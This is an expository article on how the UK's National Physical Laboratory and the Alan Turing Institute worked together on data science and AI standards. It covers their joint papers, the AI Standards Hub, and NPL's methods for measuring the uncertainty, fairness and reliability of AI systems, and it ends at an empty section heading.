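# The National Physical Laboratory and the Alan Turing Institute: their collaboration on data science and AI

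## The two institutes and their recorded links before 2022

The National Physical Laboratory (NPL), in Teddington in south-west London, is the United Kingdom's national metrology institute, which keeps the country's measurement standards. The Alan Turing Institute (the Turing), which has its offices in the British Library in London, is the national institute for data science and artificial intelligence. Since 2022 they have worked together on the AI Standards Hub, with the British Standards Institution (BSI) as the third partner. Their earlier links are more limited. Researchers with ties to the two institutes wrote papers together, and both institutes belong to the same professional alliance, but a search that was not exhaustive found no signed agreement between them from before the Hub.

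### NPL and the science of measurement

NPL dates from 1900. The government owns it and funds its core work on standards, and the rest of its income comes from industrial customers and research grants. Sundeep Bhandari, its chief digital officer, told the trade association techUK that NPL's science and engineering "drive improved confidence in data", which may help explain why a laboratory that measures time, mass and temperature became interested in algorithms.

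Metrology is the science of measurement, and it covers both the definition of units and the evaluation of how reliable a result is. A result has traceability when a documented, unbroken chain of comparisons links it to a reference, with the uncertainty stated at each step. Take a steel gauge in a factory. The factory checks it against a reference gauge, a calibration laboratory has checked that reference against a better one, and so on up to the national standard of length at NPL. Every comparison adds some doubt. If the errors at the different steps are independent, the uncertainties combine as

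$$u=\sqrt{u_1^2+u_2^2+\dots+u_n^2}$$

so two steps with uncertainties of 3 and 4 micrometres leave the factory with 5.

Measurement uncertainty is the range of values that could reasonably be attributed to the thing measured. *Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence in the Context of Metrology* (2024) states the metrologists' view that "a measurement reported without an associated uncertainty is incomplete". It divides the uncertainty of a statistical model's prediction into aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from the input data, and epistemic uncertainty, which comes from the model itself. A factory gauge comes with a calibration certificate that deals with the first kind. Nothing as settled exists for the second, which gives a measurement laboratory a reason to talk to people who build models.

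### The Turing

The Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council (EPSRC), a public research funder, and five universities (Cambridge, Edinburgh, Oxford, University College London and Warwick) set up the Turing as a charity in March 2015. It added artificial intelligence to its remit in 2017, on a government recommendation, and took on eight more partner universities in April 2018. The Alan Turing Institute's *Annual Report 2021–22* gives the institute's income for that year as £51.1 million, including £35 million from research councils, £10 million from strategic and other research partnerships, and £2.3 million from the founding members and partner universities.

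About 40% of the Turing's spending that year went to its universities as grants, and it recruited 431 Turing Fellows through an open call. People with university posts do much of the Turing's research, so an author's listed affiliation with the Turing does not show that the institute planned, paid for or even knew much about the work.

NPL could have offered the Turing industrial measurement problems, data from instruments it understood well, and long experience of stating uncertainty. The Turing could have offered access to statisticians and machine-learning researchers across thirteen universities, and later to a sizeable group working on ethics and public policy. In the Alan Turing Institute's *Annual Report 2020–21*, its trustees valued partners for bringing real-world data to test methods on and knowledge of the field the data come from.

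(Alan Turing himself worked at NPL after the Second World War, and the National Physical Laboratory's *People Full List* credits him with helping to put it at the forefront of computer technology, but that is history and no evidence of a partnership with the institute that took his name in 2015.)

### How NPL moved into data science

NPL began its data research initiative with a workshop in Cambridge on 5 December 2016, organised with the universities of Cambridge and Huddersfield. The workshop is often dated March 2017 because the write-up appeared then. *UK Workshop on Data Metrology and Standards* (Ilevbare, Athanassopoulou and Wooldridge, 2017) records 89 participants from 44 organisations.

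NPL argued for the initiative on the grounds that industry had come to depend on data whose quality nobody could vouch for. It proposed to supply "unbroken chains of data flow with quantifiable uncertainties at each step". This wording adapts the definition of traceability, replacing calibrations with data flows.

The organisers collected the delegates' views beforehand, which produced 56 industry needs. Each organisation then picked the six it thought most important. Thirty-nine needs got at least one vote, and the top 13 took two-thirds of all votes. Two tied for first with 12 votes each. One was how to make decisions from several sources of information at once, and the other was trustworthy real-time data, including quality indicators for AI algorithms and the data they produce. Certification of trusted algorithms got 8 votes. The delegates classed both AI needs as short-term (2017 to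 2018).

Based on these needs, they chose 15 priority projects, weighing the size of each opportunity against its feasibility. The projects included standards for data quality and data provenance (the record of where data came from and what has happened to them since), methods for estimating uncertainty in models that cover space and time, and an ethical standard for the whole life of a dataset. The small group that worked on the ethical standard provisionally budgeted £2 million and listed "lack of consensus on what is 'ethical' or 'right'" as a risk.

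The delegate list shows no one with a Turing affiliation. It includes people from the University of Cambridge, a founder of the Turing, and from the Lloyd's Register Foundation and the Hartree Centre, a public high-performance computing centre. The Foundation and the Hartree Centre are both recorded elsewhere as Turing partners. NPL therefore had contact with organisations linked to the Turing, but the Turing had no visible part in shaping NPL's data programme. The Measurement Fellowships, which NPL started in June 2018, were NPL's own scheme, and the Turing was not a partner in them.

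### Research with authors from both sides

The best evidence of joint work is a study of data provenance. In 2017–18 NPL initiated interviews with 22 people from its own staff and from companies in energy and environment, life sciences and health, and advanced manufacturing. *Data provenance, curation and quality in metrology* (Cheney, Chapman and colleagues, 2021) reported the results. James Cheney listed affiliations with the University of Edinburgh and the Turing, and Adriane Chapman with the University of Southampton and the Turing. The other authors were Joy Davidson of the Digital Curation Centre, a UK body that advises on looking after research data, and Alistair Forbes of NPL. Forbes had worked in the group on provenance standards at the 2016 workshop, so the study looks like a follow-up, though nobody seems to have said so in writing.

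The interviews covered what metrologists wanted from provenance records, and the answers ranged from understanding where data came from to checking its integrity, reproducing results and assessing uncertainty. The paper then compared these needs with existing tools in computer science. The main candidate was PROV, a World Wide Web Consortium standard that describes the history of data with three kinds of object. Entities are things such as a measurement, an instrument or an image file; activities are processes that use or generate entities; agents are the people, organisations or software responsible. For example, PROV can record that a laboratory (an agent) carried out a calibration (an activity) that used a particular thermometer (an entity) and produced a certificate.

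This is close to a traceability chain, but a bare PROV record has no set place for the uncertainty at each step. The designers deliberately left PROV open so that each field could add its own vocabulary. Cheney and colleagues suggested that agreed provenance for measuring devices could include the uncertainty budget (an itemised list of what contributes to the uncertainty) and the details of the calibration certificate. They also warned that no general-purpose tool can capture provenance from every system, so someone has to modify the software or the process in each case. Because it is possible to collect a lot of provenance and learn nothing from it, they advised deciding first what the record is for. Their study was published in 2022 as a chapter in a book on mathematical tools in metrology.

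NPL worked here with two researchers who had Turing affiliations, on a problem NPL chose, but this does not show that the Turing took part as an institution. Southampton only became a Turing partner in April 2018, so Chapman's Turing affiliation may well have begun after the interviews started.

A second case comes closer to a shared post. Stéphane Chrétien, a mathematician who attended the 2016 workshop for NPL, listed both NPL and the Turing as his affiliations on a paper with Hemant Tyagi, who did his part of the work while at the Turing and the University of Edinburgh. *Multi-kernel unmixing and super-resolution using the Modified Matrix Pencil method* (Chrétien and Tyagi, 2018) takes up the identification of radioactive isotopes from their gamma-ray spectra, a problem that matters for nuclear security and that they described as of particular interest at NPL. Trained spectroscopists can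 identify isotopes reliably from poor data, but standard algorithms can fail up to three-quarters of the time.

An isotope gives off gamma rays at characteristic energies, which would ideally show up as sharp lines. A detector blurs each line into a bump, and the width of the bump varies. Chrétien and Tyagi modelled the signal as $L$ groups of lines, each group with its own width of blur $\mu_l$:

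$$y(t)=\sum_{l=1}^{L}\sum_{j=1}^{K}u_{l,j}\,g\!\left(\frac{t-t_{l,j}}{\mu_l}\right),\qquad \mu_1<\mu_2<\dots<\mu_L$$

Here $t_{l,j}$ is the position of a line, $u_{l,j}$ is its strength and $g$ is the shape of the blur. The task is to recover the positions and strengths from $y$.

The method uses the Fourier transform of the signal, which breaks it into frequencies. For a bell-shaped blur, the transform of group $l$ shrinks with frequency $s$ like $\exp(-2\pi^2 s^2\mu_l^2)$, so the groups with the widest blurs fade first. At high enough frequencies, practically only the group with the narrowest blur remains. Dividing out that blur leaves a sum of oscillations, from which an existing technique (the matrix pencil method in the title) recovers the positions and strengths. The method then subtracts this group from the signal and repeats the process with the next narrowest.

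Choosing how far out to sample is delicate. If the samples are too near, the wider groups still contaminate the reading, but if they are too far, small errors left over from groups already subtracted become large, because the method divides by a number close to zero. Chrétien and Tyagi proved how to choose the range and how large the final errors can be. Lines from different groups may overlap, since only the spacing within a group matters. Errors carry forward, so the method must estimate each group much more accurately than the one after it; roughly, the permitted error is at most the square of the next group's. Chrétien and Tyagi suggested isotope identification as a possible future use of the method.

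This paper is the strongest candidate for joint research on record, because one author belonged to both institutes and the other was at the Turing. Chrétien's position at the Turing is unclear. It could have been a fellowship, a secondment or a visiting title, each of which would suggest a different relationship between the institutes.

A later paper is weaker evidence. In *Learning with Semi-Definite Programming*, Chrétien, Cucuringu and colleagues (2020) studied a family of optimisation methods for problems such as finding communities in a network. They proved a general limit on how far the answer from one noisy observation can fall short of the ideal answer. Chrétien gave an NPL email address, but the paper's affiliation line lists the Turing and not NPL. It also does not match institutions to authors, so the Turing affiliation could belong to one of his co-authors.

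### Formal agreements

Both institutes signed and announced formal agreements with other bodies in these years. The National Physical Laboratory (NPL) describes a 2015 deal with the universities of Strathclyde and Surrey on its *Strategic partners* page. NPL's *NPL and UCL collaborate on major scientific and industrial challenges* announces a memorandum of understanding (a written statement that two bodies intend to work together, usually with no binding commitment of money) with University College London. The Hartree Centre's *New partnership with The Alan Turing Institute* (2018) describes an agreement with the Turing, and the Turing's annual reports list several more.

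| Parties | Date | Form | Subject | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NPL, Strathclyde, Surrey and the responsible government department | 2015 | Partnering agreement | Climate, quantum technology, data, nuclear, medical physics and other fields | National Physical Laboratory |
| The Turing and the Hartree Centre | Announced December 2018 | Collaboration agreement | Data science and AI with high-performance computing | Hartree Centre |
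| NPL and University College London | 9 March 2020 | Memorandum of understanding | Energy materials, environment, health, large datasets, quantum technology | National Physical Laboratory |
| The Turing and the Met Office | 2020–21 | "Operational alliance" | Climate, weather and air quality | Alan Turing Institute |
| The Turing and Sheffield's Advanced Manufacturing Research Centre | 2020–21 | Memorandum of understanding | AI in manufacturing | Alan Turing Institute |

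The Turing's alliance with the Met Office is the most useful comparison, since the Met Office, like NPL, is a national scientific body with a public role. The two sides signed a document and started with two projects, one to blend satellite and surface data for environmental monitoring and one on climate change and agriculture. The money came from the Turing's AI for science and government programme. No equivalent text, date, announcement or joint budget has been found for NPL and the Turing.

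NPL is also missing from the Turing's lists of strategic partners. The 2020–21 list had five (Accenture, the Gates Foundation, the UK's defence and security agencies, HSBC and the Lloyd's Register Foundation). The 2021–22 list had eight, dropping HSBC and adding Roche, the Office for National Statistics, the air traffic company NATS and Singapore's defence research organisation. The later report does mention NPL as one of two bodies supporting the Turing in the pilot of the AI Standards Hub.

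Both institutes liked to publicise their agreements, so a formal partnership on the scale of the Met Office's would probably have left a record. Smaller arrangements could have gone unrecorded, since the Alan Turing Institute counted 30 active collaborations in 2020–21 but named only its five strategic partners. It also ran Data Study Groups, in which a team of researchers spends a couple of weeks on a problem brought by an outside organisation. One government laboratory, the Centre for Environment, Fisheries and Aquaculture Science, brought the problem of classifying plankton from images and installed the resulting algorithm on its research ship. NPL would have been a natural participant, but it is unclear whether it ever brought a problem, or whether the two institutes shared PhD students or exchanged staff.

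The gap may exist because NPL could reach the Turing's researchers through their universities and so had little need for a separate agreement with the Turing. NPL already had an academic partner for data in Strathclyde, where it jointly funds research on trusted data. It had organised its workshop with Cambridge and signed its memorandum with University College London, both founders of the Turing. This explanation is a guess, but it fits the papers, in which every Turing affiliation that can be tied to a particular person is listed alongside another employer.

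### The Alliance for Data Science Professionals

Both institutes were members of the Alliance for Data Science Professionals, which exists to set professional standards for data scientists, much as older institutions do for engineers or accountants. Besides itself and the Turing, the National Physical Laboratory lists four professional and learned societies among the Alliance's members: the Royal Statistical Society, the Institute of Mathematics and its Applications, the Operational Research Society and BCS, the chartered body for people who work in IT.

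The two institutes share membership of the Alliance with at least four other organisations, which is much less than a partnership between the two. The Alan Turing Institute wrote that in 2021–22 it had "continued to work" with the Alliance on the first set of professional standards for data science, so its involvement probably began in 2021 or earlier. No joining date has been found for NPL, which may not have joined until 2022.

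## The AI Standards Hub, from the 2022 pilot to 2026

The Hub is the first project on record that the two institutes took on as institutions. The UK government's *National AI Strategy*, published on 22 September 2021, set out a ten-year plan to make Britain "a global AI superpower", which included piloting an AI standards hub. On 12 January 2022 ministers announced that the Turing would lead the pilot, with support from BSI and NPL.

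### Technical standards and British influence

A technical standard is a document in which experts agree on requirements, methods or terms. Following one is usually voluntary, unless a law or contract requires it. Committees write standards under bodies such as the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). BSI represents the UK in both, and in Europe's three standards organisations. It dates from 1901 and publishes more than 2,700 standards a year.

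An example is ISO/IEC 42001, which covers how an organisation manages its AI systems. In Computer Weekly's *Turing launches government-backed AI standards information hub*, Scott Steedman, BSI's director-general of standards, predicted that it would be one of the most important AI standards for businesses of all sizes. A management standard covers a company's procedures but doesn't show buyers how accurate a product is, which requires an agreed way to measure accuracy.

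Suppose two suppliers each claim 95% accuracy for a tool that reads medical scans, one after 100 test cases and the other after 10,000. If the cases are independent, the standard uncertainty of an accuracy $p$ measured on $n$ cases is

$$u=\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

which comes to about 2.2 percentage points for the first supplier and 0.2 for the second. (That is before anyone asks whether the test cases resemble the hospital's patients.) If a standard required only the headline figure, the two claims would look identical. Problems of this sort are the reason for having a measurement laboratory in the Hub at all.

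The government wanted more British participation partly for commercial reasons. Its announcement, *New UK initiative to shape global standards for Artificial Intelligence*, put the number of UK businesses using AI at 432,000 and forecast more than 1.3 million by 2040, with yearly spending rising from about £63 billion to over £200 billion. Ministers hoped that the Hub would help attract investment now that the UK had left the European Union. They also wanted standards to support AI assurance, which means testing and evaluating AI systems against stated requirements and communicating the results. Standards can give companies that sell such checks the common basis they need.

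The pilot aimed to gather information about AI standards in one accessible place, bring the AI community together through events and an online platform, produce training and guidance, and explore work with similar initiatives abroad. Writing the standards remained the job of the committees.

### Who did what in the pilot

The fullest account of the pilot is *AI Standards Hub Evaluation 2023*, by Taylor, Caeiro and Pagnacco (2023) of the consultancy Oxford Information Labs. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), which had by then taken over the Hub from the culture department, commissioned the evaluation. The Turing was lead partner, liaised with the government, and contributed its research on AI and AI's effects on society. BSI knew how standards are developed and had the formal role in making them. NPL contributed its knowledge of measurement standards and of ways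 to measure confidence in AI. The government provided about £1.3 million of seed funding, and the partners made substantial contributions in kind.

In 2022, NPL described its task as supplying the "traceability and measurement standards" that would make AI trustworthy and explainable. It was pursuing the ambition of its 2016 workshop, now with the support of a government programme.

Before the launch, the partners held six roundtables, each with a different group: established AI developers, large companies buying AI, start-ups, regulators, civil society and consumer bodies, and people who already worked on standards. They also surveyed more than 300 people. According to the AI Standards Hub, every group rated the importance of standards higher than the amount of thought it had given them. One person DSIT later interviewed complained that newcomers to standards committees get only "very boring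 documents" and no introduction.

The launch on 12 October 2022 drew 108 people in person and 916 online. The website opened with a database of nearly 300 standards, published or in preparation, which users could search, filter and follow. It also had training modules, discussion forums and a database of government policies, and the partners planned a programme of events and research. The evaluators counted the pilot proper as running from October 2022 to March 2023. By the end of the pilot, the database held 346 standards, and the Hub had seven e-learning modules, two research reports and 869 registered users.

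Users searched the database over 6,000 times and clicked through to drafts on BSI's website 793 times. Their influence on the standards is much less clear. The Hub recommended that its users comment on four drafts that were open for consultation, and BSI invited newcomers to send comments to its AI committee, but Taylor and colleagues did not report whether any comment changed a standard's text. Most of the users DSIT interviewed said they could not judge the Hub's effect on the adoption of standards, which is understandable after six months.

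### Where the partnership came from

In January 2022 the government presented the Hub as the first step in delivering its AI strategy, and NPL called it "a key output" of the same strategy. Neither mentioned an earlier agreement or project between the two institutes, and nobody involved seems to have described the Hub as an outgrowth of the provenance study and Stéphane Chrétien's work on isotopes. Adrian Smith, then the Turing's director, said he was delighted that it had been "identified as the home" of the initiative, which sounds more like accepting a commission than announcing the institute's own plan.

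Taylor and colleagues provide better evidence than the press statements because they questioned the partners directly. The partners credited the department with "forming the partnership itself". They also said that during the pilot they had all come to understand each other's skills and knowledge better. NPL and the Turing would have had less to learn if they had already worked together closely for years, but the remark also covers BSI and may mostly concern the relationship with it.

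Sundeep Bhandari, who led NPL's side of the work, called the Hub "an amazing first", referring to how it brought together parts of the UK's quality infrastructure (the system of standards, measurement and accreditation behind reliable products) with government departments and academia. His remark doesn't mean that NPL and the Turing had never worked together before.

Staff biographies don't provide evidence of an earlier partnership either. Kutsekoda's *Sundeep Bhandari*, a speaker's profile from a conference in Estonia, describes a partnership "tasked with establishing and delivering" the government's Hub. *Stacie Hoffmann*, a profile on the website of the OECD's AI observatory, shows that the head of NPL's data science and AI department used to be head of digital standards at DSIT, which links NPL to the government but not to the Turing. No interview or parliamentary evidence found so far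 credits earlier NPL–Turing research with any part in the Hub.

The government wanted a project on AI standards and how to measure against them, and these three bodies were the national institutions for AI, standards and measurement. It did not need a history of joint papers to think of them. Some familiarity may still have made the arrangement easier, though press statements rarely mention such background.

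### Joint work on measurement and trustworthy AI

During the pilot, the partners consulted more than 100 people and organisations about trustworthy AI and found demand for work that cut across industries. They responded with webinars, workshops, online discussions and training. The workshop "Introduction to measurement and quantifying uncertainties for trustworthy AI" is probably the pilot's clearest example of metrology, NPL's own subject, in the Hub's programme. Taylor and colleagues credit the Hub's events to all three partners and don't name the speakers, so NPL's part in the workshop is an inference. No published result of the workshop has been found.

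The results of the forum for regulators are better documented. Early on, the partners ran two roundtables and surveys, and heard that regulators lacked the time to influence standards and often didn't understand them well. The partners then set up the AI Standards Forum for UK Regulators, which met three times during the pilot. Participation grew from 21 people to 71, from 25 regulatory bodies. DSIT, which was not a neutral judge because it funded the Hub, thought that the Hub had increased interest in AI standards across government.

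*Global Summit 2026*, the programme for the AI Standards Hub's second global summit, is the best record of named people from both institutes speaking at the same event. The summit took place in Glasgow and online on 16 and 17 March 2026. Bhandari of NPL and Christopher Nathan, a policy fellow at the Turing, shared the opening welcome with speakers from BSI and the United Kingdom Accreditation Service (UKAS), which checks the competence of the organisations that test and certify products.

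Nathan also sat on a panel about autonomous transport with Yoko Kaneko, who works on assured autonomy at NPL. The other panellists came from the University of York, Lloyd's Register and the vehicle-testing company HORIBA MIRA. They were due to discuss how to assure systems that keep learning after deployment, and what road, sea and other kinds of transport could learn from one another's safety cultures. The two institutes thus took part together in a discussion of trustworthy AI, but it lasted only an hour and does not seem to have led to a joint paper or draft standard.

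In the rest of the programme, the two institutes mostly appeared in separate sessions. Paul Duncan and Stacie Hoffmann of NPL joined speakers from Canada, Singapore and the United States to compare national approaches to testing AI. Two more NPL staff took part in an interactive session that gathered evidence on how assurance works in practice and where the gaps are. Arcangelo Leone De Castris of the Turing spoke on AI risk management with people from Google DeepMind and elsewhere, but nobody from NPL. This split follows the division of work in the pilot, where NPL covered measurement and testing and the Turing covered governance. The programme lists seven speakers from NPL, five from BSI and three from the Turing.

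### Evaluation and funding after the pilot

Taylor and colleagues called the pilot "extremely successful". MLex's *UK's AI Standards Hub shown to be having global influence, government says* reports that the government used their evaluation to argue that the Hub had given the UK an internationally recognised voice. The figures behind this are weak because they come from a survey, run by DSIT, that only 29 people answered, about 3% of registered users. Two-thirds of the 24 people who answered the relevant question, or about 16, agreed that the Hub was helping the UK to gain such a voice in standards development. The evaluators warned that the sample was small and that less engaged users were less likely to reply. They relied mainly on the partners' and DSIT's own accounts of how the partnership worked.

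The complaints in the evaluation are more informative, since people had less reason to make them. Legal agreements with outside partners took a long time because of the Hub's complicated structure. Deadlines were so short that two of the three Hub partners had to send the government estimated budgets instead of actual spending. Reporting went through the Turing, and the evaluators suggested that DSIT might deal with all three partners directly.

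The bigger worry was money. The partners said the lack of certain funding after the six-month pilot made it hard to set long-term goals. They wanted DSIT to keep contributing, but DSIT wanted them to find other funding and take full ownership. Taylor and colleagues recommended using the next six months to plan the following two to three years, and suggested DSIT could become a formal partner and pay part of the cost.

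It is unclear how this was resolved, because no budget for the Hub after March 2023 has turned up. The AI Standards Hub still named DSIT as a supporter in 2026, but that support may not have included a grant. Another possible source of support is BridgeAI, a £100 million programme from the public funder Innovate UK to spread AI in transport, construction, agriculture and the creative industries. The Alan Turing Institute's *Annual Report 2022-23* lists the Hub among the resources that the Turing would offer to BridgeAI's businesses. By 2026 Leone De Castris was leading the Turing's AI governance work for BridgeAI while supporting the Hub's development, so the two at least shared a member of staff.

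### International work

The partners dealt with foreign bodies from the start, including the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, the Standards Council of Canada and the OECD. They also considered a permanent international network of AI standards initiatives, with the Hub as its secretariat. The Paris Peace Forum's *AI Standards Hub* (2025) lists the Hub as a project for the AI Action Summit. The entry, which the Turing submitted on the Hub's behalf, emphasises human rights expertise and wider participation in standards-making.

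The Glasgow summit had more outside backing. The OECD, the UN human rights office, Partnership on AI, The Data Lab and Responsible AI UK helped to organise it, and the American and Canadian bodies from the pilot both sent speakers. By then the Hub could clearly bring the right people together, but no evaluation later than 2023 has been found that tests whether British views now count for more in the standards committees.

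### Leadership and the fourth partner

The Turing's position in the Hub appears to have weakened. Florian Ostmann, who had led the Turing's work on the Hub as its director of AI governance and regulatory innovation, had moved to the London School of Economics by the time of the Glasgow summit and spoke at the summit under his new title. The Turing sent Adam Sobey, whom its *Annual Report 2024-25* lists as mission director for sustainability, to the closing panel of senior staff. NPL sent Hoffmann, who by then also headed its new Centre for AI Measurement.

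NPL's descriptions of the partnership also changed. In January 2022 it wrote that the Turing led the pilot in partnership with the others. A later NPL page, from 2023 or after, described "a partnership between" the three and named no leader. In January 2026 NPL called itself "a founding partner", and by December 2026 it was calling itself "one of the three lead partners".

The wording alone proves little, because nobody was revising these pages carefully. In 2026 the Hub's website still described it as "a new UK initiative", and its page listing Turing staff, *The Alan Turing Institute*, still had placeholder Latin text under one job title in August.

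But UKAS, which had no part in the pilot, has since joined. The 2026 summit programme lists it as one of four partner organisations. The Hub's "About" page includes it among the organisations behind the Hub, but still describes a partnership of three. The phrase "three lead partners" may be meant to distinguish the original members from UKAS, though nobody has explained it. No announcement or revised agreement has turned up to show when UKAS joined, or whether the Turing formally gave up its role as the single lead.

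## AI measurement at NPL and the Turing's change of remit, 2023 to 2026

Alongside its work on the Hub's events and training, NPL wrote its own guidance on trustworthy AI. *A Life Cycle for Trustworthy and Safe Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Levene, Adel and colleagues, 2024) sets out how to build an AI system that people can rely on, and *Characterising and Testing the Trustworthiness of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Adel, McCrory and colleagues, 2025) sets out how to test one. DSIT paid for these two main guides as part of the Hub's programme, so some government money for the programme seems to have continued after the pilot, at least on NPL's side. Only NPL staff wrote the two guides, so they came out of the Hub but are not joint research with the Turing.

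### Metrology applied to AI

NPL wants users to be able to trace measurement information through an AI system, much as they would through a chain of calibrations. It divides the work into five problems: data provenance and quality, uncertainty quantification, interpretability, software quality and evaluation metrics.

The earlier study with James Cheney and Adriane Chapman was about provenance. *The role of national metrology institutes in artificial intelligence and machine learning*, an NPL position paper, attributes much of the difficulty of trusting AI results to people being unable to see how a system reaches its decisions or show where its data have been.

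Adel and colleagues tell developers to check that every field has the right format and type and falls within the expected range. An inconsistency that goes unnoticed can do more damage than a bad value that crashes the program, because the algorithm still gives a result. They also tell developers to check who is in the dataset. Their example is a model that diagnoses Alzheimer's disease from brain scans, where healthy people may be scarce in the data because few people have a scan without a reason. Deleting a sensitive field such as race does not reliably remove bias, since a powerful model can often infer race from a person's neighbourhood and address.

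Software quality is harder to judge when the program learns. A sorting program that puts 7 before 3 has a bug, but a classifier that gets one scan wrong may still be working as well as expected, because developers judge it by the proportion it gets right. Levene and colleagues describe three kinds of test that can help. Differential testing runs several implementations of the same algorithm on the same data and treats disagreements as signs of bugs. Metamorphic testing changes an input in a way that shouldn't affect the answer, for example by rotating an image. Rotation would be a poor test for handwritten digits, because a 6 turned upside down looks like a 9. Fuzz testing feeds the system invalid, unexpected or random data.

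Testers also need to know when they have tested enough. For ordinary software, they can measure how much of the code the tests have run. Researchers have proposed counting how many of a neural network's neurons the tests activate, but Levene and colleagues found no conclusive evidence that this works well enough. They suggest looking at the test data instead. A test proves little if its data are nearly identical to the training data or don't resemble the conditions in which people will use the system.

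### Uncertainty in a test result

The numbers in this example are illustrative. A classifier sorts scans into healthy and diseased, and it gets 450 of 500 test cases right, so its accuracy is 90%. The earlier formula for independent cases gives a standard uncertainty of

$$u=\sqrt{\frac{0.9\times 0.1}{500}}\approx 0.013$$

or about 1.3 percentage points. Going 1.96 standard uncertainties either way gives a 95% range of roughly 87.4% to 92.6%.

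This calculation assumes that the reference labels are all correct. Suppose that 2% of them, 10 of the 500, are wrong. With only two classes, correcting a label always turns a right answer into a wrong one or the reverse. The true score is therefore 440, or 88%, if all ten wrong labels are among the answers marked right, and 460, or 92%, if they are all among those marked wrong. Label errors could shift the score by up to 2 points in either direction, on top of the sampling uncertainty. Testing on 50,000 cases of the same quality would cut the standard uncertainty to about 0.13 points but would not reduce the label error. Similarly, a factory can't check its gauges more closely than its reference gauge allows. In medicine, the reference labels often rest on doctors' judgement.

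The range also doesn't account for different conditions, such as another make of scanner or older patients. Accuracy at a hospital with either could fall well outside the range, and no further calculation on the original 500 cases would reveal this. Adel and colleagues recommend testing a model on datasets with different characteristics. If it can't adapt, they suggest that its owners might disable it where this is likely to cause harm.

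A clinician also wants to know how uncertain the answer is for a particular patient. Many classifiers give a probability with each answer. Calibration analysis checks these probabilities by grouping similar ones and comparing them with the observed proportions. If a classifier gives each of 100 scans an 80% chance of showing disease but only 60 of the patients have it, the classifier is overconfident. The check needs labelled cases that the developers kept out of training, so errors in the labels affect it too.

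### The life cycle, step by step

The life cycle that Levene and colleagues propose has three layers, each with its own output.

1. **Risk analysis.** The developers work out what could go wrong, how likely it is and how much harm it would do. Levene and colleagues recommend the AI Risk Management Framework of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which has four functions. *Govern* sets policies and responsibilities, *map* describes where the system will operate and whom it could affect, *measure* analyses and tracks the risks, and *manage* decides which to deal with first. The output is a risk register, a controlled document that lists the risks and what the team did about them.
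2. **Software engineering.** The team designs, develops and deploys the system, testing it throughout. Verification asks whether they are building the product right, and validation asks whether they are building the right product. The output is an AI system, though not yet one that anybody should trust.
3. **Measurement.** The team picks the principles that matter for the application, such as robustness, privacy or fairness, and chooses metrics for the ones it can quantify. The output is an AI system that those metrics constrain.

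The team can move between the layers in either direction. For example, if a tool that marks fractures on X-rays does badly on one group of patients, the developers might add the problem to the risk register, collect more data, retrain the model and measure again. They are unlikely to release the tool until they have resolved the risks in the register.

NPL expects to innovate mostly in the third layer, where the life cycle also adds most, because NIST's framework doesn't prescribe which tests to run. But Levene and colleagues give no general thresholds for how well a system has to score. They say they left out much of the detail, partly for lack of space and partly because of gaps in current knowledge. They also make the strong assumption that the AI system already quantifies its own uncertainty.

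They then tried the life cycle on real cases. *Screening of Atrial Fibrillation using Wearable PPG Devices* (Alsuleman, Duncan and Thompson, 2025) applies it to a wearable medical device that uses AI to detect an irregular heartbeat. All three researchers worked at NPL, so the test was not independent.

### The European research agenda

NPL also led the writing of the AI section in the research agenda of MATHMET, the European Metrology Network for Mathematics and Statistics. The section is a ten-year roadmap for research on when to trust machine-learning predictions in metrology.

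According to NPL, the agenda calls for a quality framework to guide the choice of model, support checks on the algorithms and software, and deal with the quality and provenance of the data. Other laboratories should be able to reproduce the results and audit the models. The agenda also stresses the need for a standard interface for benchmarking, validating and certifying models. Delegates at NPL's 2016 workshop had wanted certified algorithms by 2018.

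NPL takes part in several European projects that test these ideas, including QUMPHY (uncertainty in heart data from wearables), MAIBAI (AI tools that read medical images, with mammography as the example) and BioAirMet (automatic monitoring of pollen and fungal spores). They suit a metrology institute because each starts from an instrument or image and a fairly definite question.

### Behaviour that is hard to measure

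Explainability, unlike accuracy, has no agreed metrics. Adel and colleagues say this is because researchers took it up only recently and because the quality of an explanation depends on who receives it. Two clinicians can read the same explanation of a diagnosis and disagree about whether it is acceptable, and the patient may not understand it.

Levene and colleagues describe three ways of evaluating explanations. The most realistic is to have an expert use the system on a real task, such as a radiologist testing the fracture software. Asking non-experts to choose the best of several explanations is cheaper. The cheapest way is to use a proxy that needs no people, such as the depth of a decision tree, on the grounds that people understand short trees more easily. Adel and colleagues likewise prefer simple explanations, so an explanation of an image classification should point to as few pixels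 as possible. Such proxies are easy to compute and compare, but a short explanation can still be wrong about why the model made its decision.

Fairness has several competing definitions. Demographic parity requires a model to approve each group at the same rate. Avoiding disparate treatment means giving the same answer to people who differ only in a sensitive characteristic such as gender. Suppose two groups of applicants to a school have different exam results. A model that uses only the results avoids disparate treatment, but it will probably admit the two groups at different rates and so fail to meet demographic parity. A laboratory can measure both quantities accurately, but measurement can't determine which one the school should care about.

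Adel and colleagues' demonstration of bias testing isn't convincing. They used a dataset of bank customers in which women made up 56% of those who left the bank. They trained a generative model on the data, and women made up 57% of the leavers among the artificial customers it produced. They concluded that simple rebalancing could not fix the imbalance. But the model had learned its patterns from the original data, so it would have reproduced the imbalance whatever the cause. Their suggestion to collect more real data, possibly from other banks, was sounder.

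Trust is also awkward to measure. Levene and colleagues cite an experiment on automatic parking that measured drivers' trust by how close they let the car get before taking over, with a shorter distance indicating more trust. This is a sensible way to measure how much people trust a car, but it doesn't measure whether the car is trustworthy, since a driver can easily trust a bad one.

NPL's main answer is to tie each measurement to a purpose. Adel and colleagues want every evaluation to begin by stating what the system is for and which functions are being tested, and then to report qualitative results alongside the numbers. In its position paper, NPL says most metrology institutes are unlikely to have in-house expertise on the social side of AI, and recommends finding partners who do. It would probably leave the continuing certification of AI products to regulators and specialist bodies.

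In October 2025 NPL invited people from government, industry and academia to a two-day meeting on these problems. The questions listed in NPL's *Bushy House Scientific meetings* included how to measure the quality of training data and whether non-experts can interpret AI outputs with confidence. *Getting the Measure of AI* (Wright, Clarke and colleagues, 2026) summarised the discussion, and a short article by Hoffmann with the same title listed five principles from the report. One is to shift from measuring models to measuring the real-world effects of whole systems. This would give buyers more relevant evidence but make comparisons harder, because results in a hospital, for example, also depend on its staff, patients and procedures.

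### The Centre for AI Measurement

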